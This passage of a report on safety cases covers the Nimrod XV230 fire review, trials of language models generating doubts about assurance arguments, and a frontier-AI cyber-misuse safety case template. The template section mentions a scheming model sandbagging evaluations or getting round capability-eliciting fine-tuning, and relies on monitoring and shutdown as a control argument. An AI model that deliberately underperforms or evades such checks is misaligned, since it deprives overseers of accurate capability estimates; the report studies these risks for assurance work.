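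| A fuel leak is "improbable", with one coupling leak per million flying hours | Couplings were leaking about 30 times a year in 1988 | Ask the maintenance crews and read their records |
| No hazard from the valve just ahead of the compartment | Fuel could overflow from it during refuelling and run back inside | Read reports of earlier incidents |

Little checking was needed to question the estimate for leaks. If it was a rate for the whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required about 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night. The gap is smaller if the estimate was a rate for each coupling, because an aircraft has many couplings. The Military Aviation Authority calls the estimate far too optimistic either way. Nobody had to wait for new data, since the figure for 1988 was already thirteen years old when BAE started work.

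The safety case thus correctly listed the fatal hazard as unresolved, but gave several wrong reasons not to worry about it. The Military Aviation Authority points out that belief in the nonexistent fire suppression system may have discouraged people from thinking further about fire.

A proper investigation would have put three facts together: fuel could get into the compartment, the duct there was hot during flight, and nothing would put out a fire. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, quotes the review's conclusion that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. This conclusion is credible because people in the RAF already had most of the information. Somebody would still have had to act on it, for example by stopping the use of the duct in flight.

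### Why the open hazards did not stop the sign-off

In an Assurance 2.0 case, one open defeater anywhere in the main argument leaves the top claim unsupported. The Nimrod's open hazards were on record, but the ministry still accepted the safety case.

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had described how this can happen in safety cases generally, in a January 2008 article that Haddon-Cave recommends. Authors draw a diagram with the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the hazard log, which lists the hazards and their status, as evidence. Because the log exists, the claim appears to be supported, but a log in which 40% of the hazards are still open is evidence against it. Readers discover this only if they open the log and check the entries.

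In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed that developers should document their search for defeaters the way safety engineers already document hazards in a log. The Nimrod had records of that kind, yet its safety case was signed off with hazards still open. Recording a doubt achieves little unless approval of the system depends on whether the doubt is resolved.

The review found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To anyone who assumed this, the safety case only documented what everybody already knew, and the open hazards were just unfinished paperwork.

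Thirty years of service is evidence of safety, but weaker than it sounds. By the rule of thumb used for testing airliners, thirty years without a particular kind of accident gives only about an even chance of another thirty without one, provided nothing changes. But a good deal had changed for the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave lists heavier use from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and growing maintenance problems as the ministry kept postponing the ageing aircraft's retirement. There had also been warnings during those thirty years. An earlier Nimrod crew had ditched in the sea after electrical and mechanical failures punctured a fuel tank and started a fire that the crew could not put out. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were another warning, but people had come to regard them as normal.

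The assumption would have been easier to challenge if somebody had written it beside each open hazard. An engineer who read "We can accept fuel near this duct because the fleet has flown for 30 years" could have asked whether the duct had been hot all that time, and how often fuel had leaked near it. Assurance 2.0 would have required such a sentence for a residual risk, but people could accept the Nimrod case as a whole without recording why any particular hazard could be closed or left open.

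A rule requiring BAE to close every hazard before the handover would not have been enough, though. An engineer in a hurry could have closed this one by citing the fire suppression system, which did not exist. Software that tracks open doubts would not have flagged the error, because it doesn't check whether the cited equipment exists. The rule would have helped only if it led someone to examine the entry who knew the aircraft or went to see it.

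*DesCert* raises the opposite objection. Accidents like this one have many causes, including bad design, poor maintenance and weak management. If a safety case covered them all in full, no evaluator would have time to find its flaws. The report argues that the Nimrod case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition never meet outside the combustion chamber.

That is a good argument against long cases, and a team that records every conceivable doubt should take it seriously, but it is a weaker argument against investigating doubts. Engineers who started from the simple requirement would still have needed to ask where fuel and heat could meet, and the answer depended on details about a valve, some seals and the air conditioning. They would have known from the requirement which details to look for first.

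### Safety on paper

Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond the Nimrod. He wrote that military safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, and he listed twelve common faults. Many cases were long and repetitive, partly to justify their price. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote them in back offices, mainly to comply with a rule. Auditors checked that people had followed the process, but not whether the content was true. Finished cases then went unused. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, gave full access to the Nimrod safety case.

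Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, several years before the Nimrod fire. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

One of the twelve faults is, in effect, confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave wrote that safety cases argued that a platform was safe when they should have examined why its hazards might make it unsafe. He wanted to call them "risk cases" for this reason. He also wanted the armed services or their regulator to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 he called them invaluable when used properly.

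In a related proposal that Haddon-Cave endorsed, John McDermid and Kelly, both at York, said a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and indicate where more work is needed. The conclusion of such a case can include an open hazard, whereas authors who simply claim that the aircraft is safe have to resolve the hazard or leave it unmentioned.

### How the organisations responded

On the day the Nimrod review was published, Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth apologised for the mistakes that had been made (Ministry of Defence, *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review*, 2009).

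BAE's first reaction was more guarded. The company told Bloomberg that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE apologised a day after the report was published. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), it accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and said it had already made improvements after the Board of Inquiry's 2007 report.

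That was narrower than Haddon-Cave's criticism. He had found that BAE breached its contract by failing to use reasonable care and skill, and had accused it of putting up "a wall of denial and obfuscation", words quoted in Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009). The same release describes a public lecture two weeks after the review, where someone asked BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, about the accident. He replied that the inquiry had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, and that he would not be blown off course by comments about 19 people. The campaign opposes the arms trade and had protesters outside the hall, so its account is not neutral.

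QinetiQ first said that it needed time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it. It then appointed Sir Robert Nelson, a retired High Court judge, to oversee its own investigation and to examine how it organised its advisory work.

### What changed in British practice

On 16 December 2009, Ainsworth told the House of Commons how the government would carry out the review's recommendations. Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 in a statement the same day, *Nimrod Review* (2009). They included an independent airworthiness regulator, named "duty holders" and a new approach to safety cases. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists the ministry's relationship with industry as the third area of reform, after the regulator and the management of airworthiness.

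The regulator became the Military Aviation Authority. It requires the people accountable for the risk to life from flying an aircraft to show how they manage that risk in a safety case. The case must cover the aircraft's whole life and include procedures and people as well as equipment. In its manual, the authority devotes a chapter to what went wrong with the Nimrod. It also warns there that the system depends on somebody with the skill to challenge a case's claims and assumptions, and that organisations often overlook this skill.

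Some of the reforms did not take hold. The manual still uses the name "safety case" and the old definition, in which the argument is that the system is safe. The authority also found that too many cases still collected evidence without a clear argument connecting it to the claims. Equipment teams often still managed the cases. The authority therefore commissioned a study. In October 2016, seven years after the review, the study recommended cases built around an argument and kept up to date throughout an aircraft's life.

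The ministry's contractors work to a separate document, Defence Standard 00-056. Guidance published with its 2007 issue advised people to keep trying to refute a safety case for as long as the system exists, and to record any counter-evidence, meaning evidence that might undermine an argument they had already accepted. This is close to the approach in Assurance 2.0. The guidance came too late for the Nimrod safety case, but it preceded Haddon-Cave's review by two years, so it was not one of his reforms.

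The October 2023 issue of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall". That change does not by itself make the search for counter-evidence compulsory, because the ministry publishes its guidance on how to comply as a separate part of the standard. The requirements include clauses on hazard tracking and independent safety audits. They also allow only accountable people to judge that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, so a contractor cannot make that judgement alone.

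However, tracking covers only hazards that have already been identified, and nobody had identified the valve ahead of the Nimrod's dry bay as one. The standard also binds a contractor only as far as the contract applies it, and the ministry can remove requirements that do not fit a project. Anyone who wants a contractor to look for evidence against its own safety case would therefore do well to write that into the contract.

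## Doubts generated by language models: telling sound objections from false alarms

A contractor that must look for evidence against its own safety case can now use a large language model to help. In less time than an engineer needs to read part of the case, the model can list dozens of reasons why the argument in that part might fail. Some of these doubts will be sound, while others will be vague, already answered or wrong about the system. Engineers then spend less time thinking up doubts and more time deciding which to investigate.

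### Early trials

Gohar and colleagues (2024) published CoDefeater, a process for finding defeaters with a language model, and tried it on the CERN case and a case for a small drone. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, describe what is almost certainly the CERN half of this trial. The model had to find doubts about 58 claims. Human assessors compared its answers with the doubts people had already recorded, and rated each as a complete match, a partial match or no match. The model's answers completely matched more than half of the recorded doubts. CoDefeater also produced feasible doubts that people had not foreseen.

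Matching a human list is an odd test, though, because a sound doubt that no person had thought of counts as a miss. As Graydon and Lehman point out, a model that had memorised the published CERN case would also score well without any skill at finding doubts.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) first tested GPT-4 Turbo with 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Its answers averaged 1.4 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), which the team compared to a grade of A.

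The model did worse at finding doubts in real arguments. In a follow-up, *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, the same team gave it eight fragments of the CERN case and one from an air traffic control case. Two assessors rated the results from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

| What the model received | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The argument only | 4.72 |
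| The argument and a description of the system | 4.00 |
| The argument, a description and one worked example | 3.89 |
| The argument and one worked example | 2.94 |

The worked example, a light that turns on unless the bulb is defective, helped more than a description of the system did, but the best result was still only "moderately reasonable". The model was evidently not good at raising defeaters, despite its knowledge of the rules for them.

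### What developers made of 171 doubts

In the most informative trial, the people who had written the assurance cases judged the doubts. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, used GPT-4 to generate 171 doubts about nine fragments of the cases for two industrial systems, CERN's machine protection system and a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Reviewers scored how informative each doubt was, and the developers of each case judged whether it was reasonable. The table combines their result with figures from Viger's talk of the same name (2025). The last column is calculated from the percentages.

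| Finding | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The doubt gives a concrete flaw, location and reason | About 52% | 89 |
| The developers confirmed a reasonable doubt or an error in the argument | 25% | 43 |
| The doubt is irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair | About 5% | 9 |

Outright nonsense was therefore rare, but a specific, well-written doubt still had no better than an even chance of holding up. The developers confirmed 43 doubts, so at least 46 of the 89 concrete ones went unconfirmed. The developers were also judging criticism of their own work, so they may have rejected some doubts too readily.

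Eight practitioners then used the method while working on assurance cases. They added about 32% of the model's doubts to their cases and found the method especially useful as a check after their own first attempt. About 23% of the doubts came only from people and about 30% only from the model. If both figures are shares of the same total, people and the model both found the remaining 47%, and roughly three in five of the model's doubts duplicated ones people found. Still, each found doubts the other missed, which is a good reason to use a model but not to rely on it alone. Critical Systems Labs, which took part in the research, has since added the method to its Socrates editor.

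GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would almost certainly produce less nonsense. But *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) still names CoDefeater and the method Viger and colleagues tested as its examples of automatic defeater generation. It also argues that most tools for generating assurance arguments rely on a model's general knowledge instead of the product's own documents, so the output can be well formed but unsound. A stronger model doesn't solve this by itself, because without the wiring diagram it can't establish whether the braking system has a second power supply.

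### Two doubts under review

In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) re-analyse the doubts from the Viger trial and describe how reviewers scored two of them. Each part of a doubt gets 0 if it is missing or unusable, 1 if it is generic and 2 if it is specific and reasonable.

| Part | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | It is uncertain whether the radar and machine-learning system can keep a safe distance (1) | The machine relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss (2) |
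| Where | Reliance on a system whose inner workings nobody has analysed (0) | A numbered claim in the case (2) |
| Why it matters | Engineers may be unable to predict or prevent failures they do not understand (2) | The argument assumes the monitors always give timely warning, so a fault in them could lead to failure (1) |

Based on these scores, a reviewer would accept the CERN doubt for investigation and reject the cruise control doubt as written. Acceptance at this stage means only that the doubt is clear enough to investigate. Rohlinger and colleagues say the CERN doubt requires evidence of reliability. To get it, an engineer would read the numbered claim, find out whether anything else would detect a stray beam and what happens when a monitor fails, and then look for failure records. The engineer would also check the existing case, which already includes a doubt about damage to the signal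 path between the monitors and the rest of the protection system. If the existing doubts cover the problem, the new one is redundant.

The cruise-control doubt lost one point for being vague about the flaw and two for not identifying a claim. But its reason got full marks, and an unanalysed machine-learning component is a legitimate worry. Someone should ask which claim the doubt threatens before discarding it.

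An automatic filter can discard many such doubts. Rohlinger and colleagues' filter gives a location score of 0 to any doubt that does not refer to a labelled part of the case. In a test set of 42 cruise-control doubts, it gave 19 a score of 0. One human reviewer gave that score to ten doubts and the other to only one.

The reviewers differed on much else too. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

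κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. When the two reviewers scored the reasons given in the cruise-control doubts, they chose the same score 42 times out of 75, or 56%. But both gave most reasons the top score, so they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance, and kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of the doubts in either case was 0.44. One reviewer's low score is therefore weak grounds for discarding a doubt.

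Rohlinger and colleagues also trained small classifiers, programs that assign scores automatically, mainly on doubts where the two reviewers agreed. On the disputed doubts, their preferred classifier reached an average F1 of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A score seems to have counted as correct if it matched either reviewer, because the classifier reached only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately. It also gave the top score to between 86% and 95% of the flaws and reasons in each set, so it did little to distinguish between them. Even a perfect classifier would only predict how reviewers rate the wording of a doubt, so somebody would still have to check whether the doubt is true.

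### Sorting doubts by type

Gohar and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy gives reviewers another way to organise a long list of defeaters. They searched two decades of literature for safety arguments that included defeaters and ended up with only six arguments from ten papers, including their own work on drones. Two of the researchers labelled the defeaters independently, and the team merged the labels into seven categories.

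| Category | Source of the doubt | Example from a drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | A flaw in the reasoning | The authors conclude from two one-minute flights that the battery will last for eight minutes |
| Contextual | Faults, human error, settings, monitoring or surroundings | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission |
| Evidence validity | Unsuitable tests, data or measurements | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
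| Requirements | Missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent requirements | The published radio range may not allow for trees and buildings |
| Structural | Weaknesses in the design | The transmitter has no backup |
| Adversarial | Deliberate interference | Somebody jams the radio |
| Uncertainty | Gaps in knowledge, randomness or something unforeseen | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle |

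Grouping the doubts by category brings likely duplicates together and helps a team send each doubt to the right person. A test engineer can check whether the wind tests included turbulence, but a question about jamming needs a security specialist. The category can also suggest a remedy. More data may fill a gap in knowledge, whereas random turbulence calls for a wider safety margin. If a model has produced sixty doubts about faults and none about requirements, the team can ask it for doubts about requirements next.

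The categories also help with an objection from Graydon and Lehman. They note that published "defeaters" are sometimes failure conditions, such as a loss of power, and ask whether searching for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis or replaces it. A team could first check contextual and structural doubts against its hazard log, and focus more on doubts about reasoning and evidence, which the log is less likely to contain.

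The taxonomy can't separate sound doubts from false alarms. "The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission" may be a serious doubt about one drone but irrelevant to another that plans its own flights. Gohar and colleagues had not yet tested the taxonomy with users. They acknowledge that its categories overlap and that people who follow them too closely may miss new kinds of doubt.

They suggest giving the taxonomy to language models to improve the models' output. Graydon and Lehman suggest giving checklists of defeaters to people instead, since a model may only reproduce patterns that would fit on a checklist. To compare the two ideas, one group of engineers could review a case with a model and another with the taxonomy, and independent experts could count the sound doubts each group found and the hours it took.

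### Wasted hours and missed warnings

Viger argues that bad doubts generated by language models pose little risk because engineers treat a defeater as a question to review. An invented defeater therefore makes them too cautious rather than giving them false confidence in the system's safety.

This is right about a single doubt, but a large number of them can do harm by leaving engineers less time to inspect the actual system. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to screen a doubt and two hours to refute it. Screening all 171 would take 28 hours. Refuting the 128 that the developers did not confirm would take another 256 hours, or more than six working weeks, and those doubts came from only nine fragments.

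Adding the whole list of machine-generated doubts to an Assurance 2.0 case would also immediately keep it from being completed, even if the doubts were vague. It makes more sense to hold them in a separate queue until a person adopts them. But queued doubts don't affect the case, so a sound one can be lost without anybody noticing unless the team has to give a reason for each dismissal.

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop checking carefully. If only two doubts in a hundred are sound, a reviewer who rejects all of them is right 98% of the time but misses both sound ones. Better models may make this harder to prevent, because their mistakes will be more plausible. Graydon and Lehman stress that supervising a model's output is a different task from doing the work oneself, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments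 and concluded that none had shown the approach to be effective. The models in those studies are now out of date, but the question about supervision is still open.

A team can test its reviewers by slipping ten doubts it already knows to be sound into the queue and counting how many they reject. A second person could also re-read a random sample of the rejected doubts. The team should consider how serious the consequences would be if a doubt were true, as well as how likely it is. A doubt with a 5% chance of revealing a fatal fault deserves two hours of work, while a more likely doubt about a badly worded heading can wait. Some researchers use models to estimate such probabilities, as the case about AI cyber misuse will show.

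### Can a model also write the refutation?

If refuting false alarms takes most of the time, the obvious step is to have a model refute them too. In January 2024, Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues proposed, as future work, that GPT-4 Turbo suggest how to mitigate each defeater and that an expert review and refine its suggestions.

Viger's argument about harmless errors does not extend to refutations. In an example from his own talk, an engineer asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model replies that infrared sensors make it safe, although the car has none. If the model had invented the sensors while raising a doubt, such as "the infrared sensors may fail", the engineer would have lost a few minutes. In a refutation, the same invention would dismiss a real doubt about braking in the dark, and the claim would regain its support.

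People make this mistake without AI. The Nimrod case, for example, cited a fire suppression system that did not exist. But a model could produce hundreds of such answers in an afternoon, all fluent and in the correct format.

Using a second model to check the objections is a doubtful safeguard. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that language models were unreliable at spotting safety problems in machine-written advice in regulated fields such as finance. Models often disagreed about the same text, and the text's linguistic style could affect how consistent their judgements were. This is only indirect evidence, because financial advice is not engineering. Direct evidence is recent, since according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025) no earlier work had explored using language models to automate the review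 of assurance cases.

Bloomfield and colleagues leave it to people to judge a refutation, as with any other argument. If a model wrote the refutation, finding it convincing should not be enough. Someone who knows the system and did not write the prompt should first note what it would take to answer the doubt. They should then open every document the model cites, check that it applies to the current version, and inspect the equipment where possible. Finally, they should try to defeat the refutation, for example by looking for conditions in which its evidence would not hold. The record should also show that a model wrote the refutation, as the cards designed by Gohar and colleagues allow.

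Such a check may take nearly as long as writing the refutation by hand. A model saves the most time when its answer is easy to verify, for example when it finds the one page in a 400-page manual that gives a switch's rating. For a doubt about a catastrophic failure, there is a good case for having an engineer investigate independently before comparing the result with the model's.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from people who do so despite struggling. Where the struggle only involves finding documents and formatting arguments, little is lost if a model takes it over. But an engineer who works out why one doubt is false may notice that another is true, and a team that only approves finished refutations loses that chance.

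## A safety case for AI cyber misuse: unresolved doubts, residual risk and confidence

In November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a partly built safety case about AI and cyberattacks. It sets out how a developer could argue that a new model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because, even without safeguards, it isn't capable enough to help attackers. Researchers call this an inability argument. A developer whose model is capable enough has to argue instead that safeguards will stop it from doing harm (a control argument) or that it will reliably behave well (a trustworthiness argument).

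The template's eight defeaters were all unresolved. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Steve Barrett and five co-authors used the template to try out Assurance 2.0 on AI. They asked how likely each doubt was to prove valid, which doubts developers should address first, and how confident anyone could be in the result.

### From cyber risk to test scores

The top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide it into a claim about conventional attacks, which use techniques people already understand and observe, and a claim about novel attacks, which would use AI in ways nobody yet knows.

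For conventional attacks, developers list "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and a few weeks, looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI system "uplifts" this person if it lets them perform as well as an attacker from a higher tier, the lowest of which is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years' experience. Developers must examine at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

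Evaluators can't test a model by having it attack a real water company, so they use "capture-the-flag" exercises as a proxy. In these, the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The evidence for safety is that the model scored no higher than an apprentice would. Sideclaims then have to establish that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the apprentice's score is realistic, and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. The evaluators might miss some of that ability because they made too little effort, for example by giving the model no tools, or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

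Nobody can write such exercises for novel attacks, so the developer commits to watching for these attacks after release, revising the safety case if one appears, and taking the system offline quickly if the case fails. This part of the inability case is therefore a control argument.

The table lists the eight defeaters. Its last column gives later estimates by Barrett's team of how likely each was to be sustained.

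| Doubt | Suggested response | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A novel attack may do harm faster than monitoring can catch it | None given | 71% |
| Developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a model | None given | 67% |
| Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the risk models omit them | Work with national cybersecurity authorities | 69% |
| Evaluators may pick tasks that the model does badly | Outside validation, or a standard for tasks | 66% |
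| Combined test scores may miss real capabilities | Outside validation, or a standard for tasks | 68% |
| Other people may find better ways to enhance a model and keep them private | Cautious thresholds | 62% |
| Attackers, especially states, may have better training data than the evaluators | Cautious thresholds | 73% |
| A scheming model may get round the fine-tuning that evaluators use to reveal its abilities | Watch the model family for sudden jumps in capability | 19% |

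A cautious threshold requires the model to fall short of the danger level by some margin. The right margin depends on how much attackers could add to the model, which the evaluators can't see if these two doubts are correct.

Goemans and colleagues also leave three completeness claims in the template as assumptions without evidence. The first is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack, which they consider true by logic because the two are opposites. Under their definitions the two aren't quite opposites, because a technique that researchers have described but no attacker has used is neither "currently observed" nor "unknown". Defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional would close the gap. The other two assumptions are harder to repair. One is that the team has thought of every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and the other is that low effort and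 sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability.

Another weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the template counts only improvements in an attacker's skill. A criminal who uses AI to send ten thousand tailored phishing messages instead of ten has not moved up a skill tier. AISI describes the work as a proof of concept that covers only some of the arguments a full case would need. A full case might also argue that the developer has an appropriate safety culture.

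### Three rounds of challenge

Barrett and colleagues compare the people who write a safety case to defence lawyers. They will argue for their system even if they try to be fair, so the organisation should appoint others to argue against it. The writing team should include at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and AI specialists. Three rounds of challenge follow:

1. The team attacks its own case in regular sessions. It can use a checklist, a language model, or a "pre-mortem", in which people suppose that the case has failed and ask what most likely went wrong.
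2. Experts from elsewhere in the organisation, who did not help to build the case, look for more doubts.
3. Outsiders do the same. They may be testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers.

The team revises the case after each round, so the outsiders can concentrate on what the insiders missed. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Public examples of external review are rare for AI, although outsiders reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in 2026.

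Unlike a courtroom, the first two rounds have no independent judge. Everyone involved works for the developer, which also decides whether it has answered each doubt. Opposite biases may not cancel out when one side has more time, more information and the final say.

The checklist has 19 questions about fallacies, the future, completeness and cognitive biases. Some can expose specific flaws in the argument. One is whether any part of the case relies on the conclusion it is meant to support, as it would if evaluators had designed a test on the assumption that AI lacks the ability in question. Another is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout, since "uplift" might mean something stricter at the top of the argument than at the bottom. Other questions are easy to satisfy, because a team can truthfully say that it has "acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable" without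 having learned anything about its system.

A flow chart then shows how to investigate each exploratory defeater and assign its status, using the same rules as in the electric-light example. Under those rules, the claim of "no unacceptable cyber risk" is unsupported until the developer has resolved each of the template's eight doubts by refuting it, repairing the flaw or accepting the risk.

### Fifty copies of one model

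Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to estimate how likely each defeater was to be sustained. In this method, experts make separate forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The researchers lacked the time and contacts to recruit human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist.

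Each instance gave a probability. If the standard deviation of the answers was below ten percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise the instances saw a summary and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards instances whose answers had varied less between rounds. The team repeated the procedure ten times for each defeater, and the results varied little, with standard deviations of four to seven points.

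They had first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were posted after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Its answers also tended to vary more on the questions it got wrong (p = 0.053), so disagreement within the panel may be a useful warning of error.

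This is encouraging for forecasting, but the defeaters differ from the Metaculus questions, which each had a definite answer. Whether a developer would resist a shutdown has no definite answer until somebody names the developer, the model and the circumstances, and a template isn't about any particular developer. It is also hard to know what a probability of 71% refers to when the team's results word the defeater as "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", because the word "may" makes that statement almost certainly true.

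The small spread between runs shows that the procedure is repeatable, which matters to outside assessors who want to check it, but it doesn't show that the procedure is accurate. Fifty instances of one model have the same training and therefore the same blind spots, and calling one an economist doesn't give it new information. The weighting also favours instances that keep their first answer, although the purpose of a Delphi panel is to let people change their minds. A current model would forecast much better than GPT-4o-mini, but it would still need to be told which system the doubt was about. The team suggests using human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

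By these estimates, the chance that none of the eight doubts is justified is at most 27%, because one of them alone has a 73% chance of being justified. If the doubts were independent, that chance would be about one in 3,700. Barrett's team expects further work on the case to remove or reduce most of the doubts, so the figures apply to the template as published, not to a finished case.

### Which doubt to tackle first

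As a worked example, Barrett and colleagues expanded the part of the template about novel attacks, using invented details. They added the claim that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within a day of the top claim becoming false. The sideclaim is that these activities follow one another without delay.

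Two added doubts concern detection and shutdown. Past attacks, which did not involve AI, have gone unnoticed for many weeks. Executives under pressure to keep the system online might also ignore the emergency plan, even if it worked well in a test.

Their rule for choosing between doubts has three steps. Developers should begin with any doubt that challenges the reasoning of the case. Next come doubts that would force large changes to the argument or the system if they proved right, because such changes could make work on other doubts worthless. Developers then rank the remaining doubts by a score:

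score = (probability that the doubt is sustained + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort.

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1, and a team can give them different weights. In the example, neither doubt challenges a reasoning step or requires much larger changes than the other, so the choice between them depends on the score. These figures are also invented.

| | Detection doubt | Shutdown doubt |
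|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is sustained | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gain in confidence if refuted | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort to investigate | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | **1.38** | **0.85** |
| Possible change if sustained | Make the system less able to produce novel attacks, then test it again | Have an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions |

The detection doubt therefore comes first. The gain in confidence hardly affects the result, since the scores without it would be 1.25 and 0.81. Adding the gain to the probability is also odd, because developers get the gain only if they refute the doubt, and the probability is the chance that they won't. The formula leaves out how much harm would follow if the doubt were right, so a team that relied on it could put off an unlikely but catastrophic problem for a long time.

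The formula also treats doubts as independent, but Barrett's team points out that one test may settle two doubts, or that confirming one doubt may lead to a redesign that makes another irrelevant. The first two steps of the rule need no numbers and are probably the more useful part.

### Two ways to add up confidence

The example has seven components that somebody has to judge. Three are pieces of evidence, one for each subclaim, three are sideclaims about that evidence, and the last is the sideclaim about delays. Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, then combined these using two methods that Bloomfield and Rushby propose.

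The *product* method multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.17. The *sum of doubts* method subtracts each probability from 1 and adds up the results, which gives a total doubt of 1.5. Confidence is then at least 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. Barrett's team rounds this up to zero and takes it to suggest a confidence of zero. But zero is only a lower bound, and any level of confidence would satisfy it.

The sum of doubts follows from a basic rule of probability. For two components A and B,

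P(A or B is false) = P(A is false) + P(B is false) − P(both are false).

The last term can't be negative, so leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger. The same reasoning extends to any number of components: the probability that at least one is false is no more than the sum of their separate doubts. In a deductive argument, the parent claim can be false only if at least one component is false. Therefore

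P(claim) ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts).

Adding the doubts together doesn't require them to be independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby correctly say that the method needs only weak assumptions. The sum equals the probability that at least one component is false when the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two components can be false together. Barrett's team mistakenly writes that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent. Independent doubts can prove right at the same time, and the sum then counts the same occasion more than once. The mistake doesn't change any of the team's results.

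The relation between the doubts can matter a great deal, though. Suppose there are seven components, each with a probability of 90%.

| How the doubts are related | Probability that all seven components are true |
|---|---|
| No two components can be false together | 30% |
| The doubts are independent | 48% |
| The components are either all true or all false | 90% |

The sum of doubts gives the top figure and the product gives the middle one. Bloomfield and Rushby expect reasonable estimates to lie between the two. The bottom row shows that the true figure can be higher if the doubts have a common cause. They may well have one in the cyber example, because the same budget and staff could support monitoring, revision and shutdown.

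Bloomfield and Rushby also defend multiplying the probabilities without assuming that the claims are independent. They argue that people who assess one claim in a sound case implicitly take the rest of the case to be true. The assessors' numbers are then conditional probabilities, which can correctly be multiplied. This defence is valid if assessors think that way, but that would be hard to check.

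Now suppose a decision-maker wants 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, and all seven components have the same probability p. The sum of doubts requires

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929,

and the product requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927.

Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, because the 5% total doubt allowed leaves about 0.7% for each. The methods almost agree because two doubts this small would rarely both prove right. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93%.

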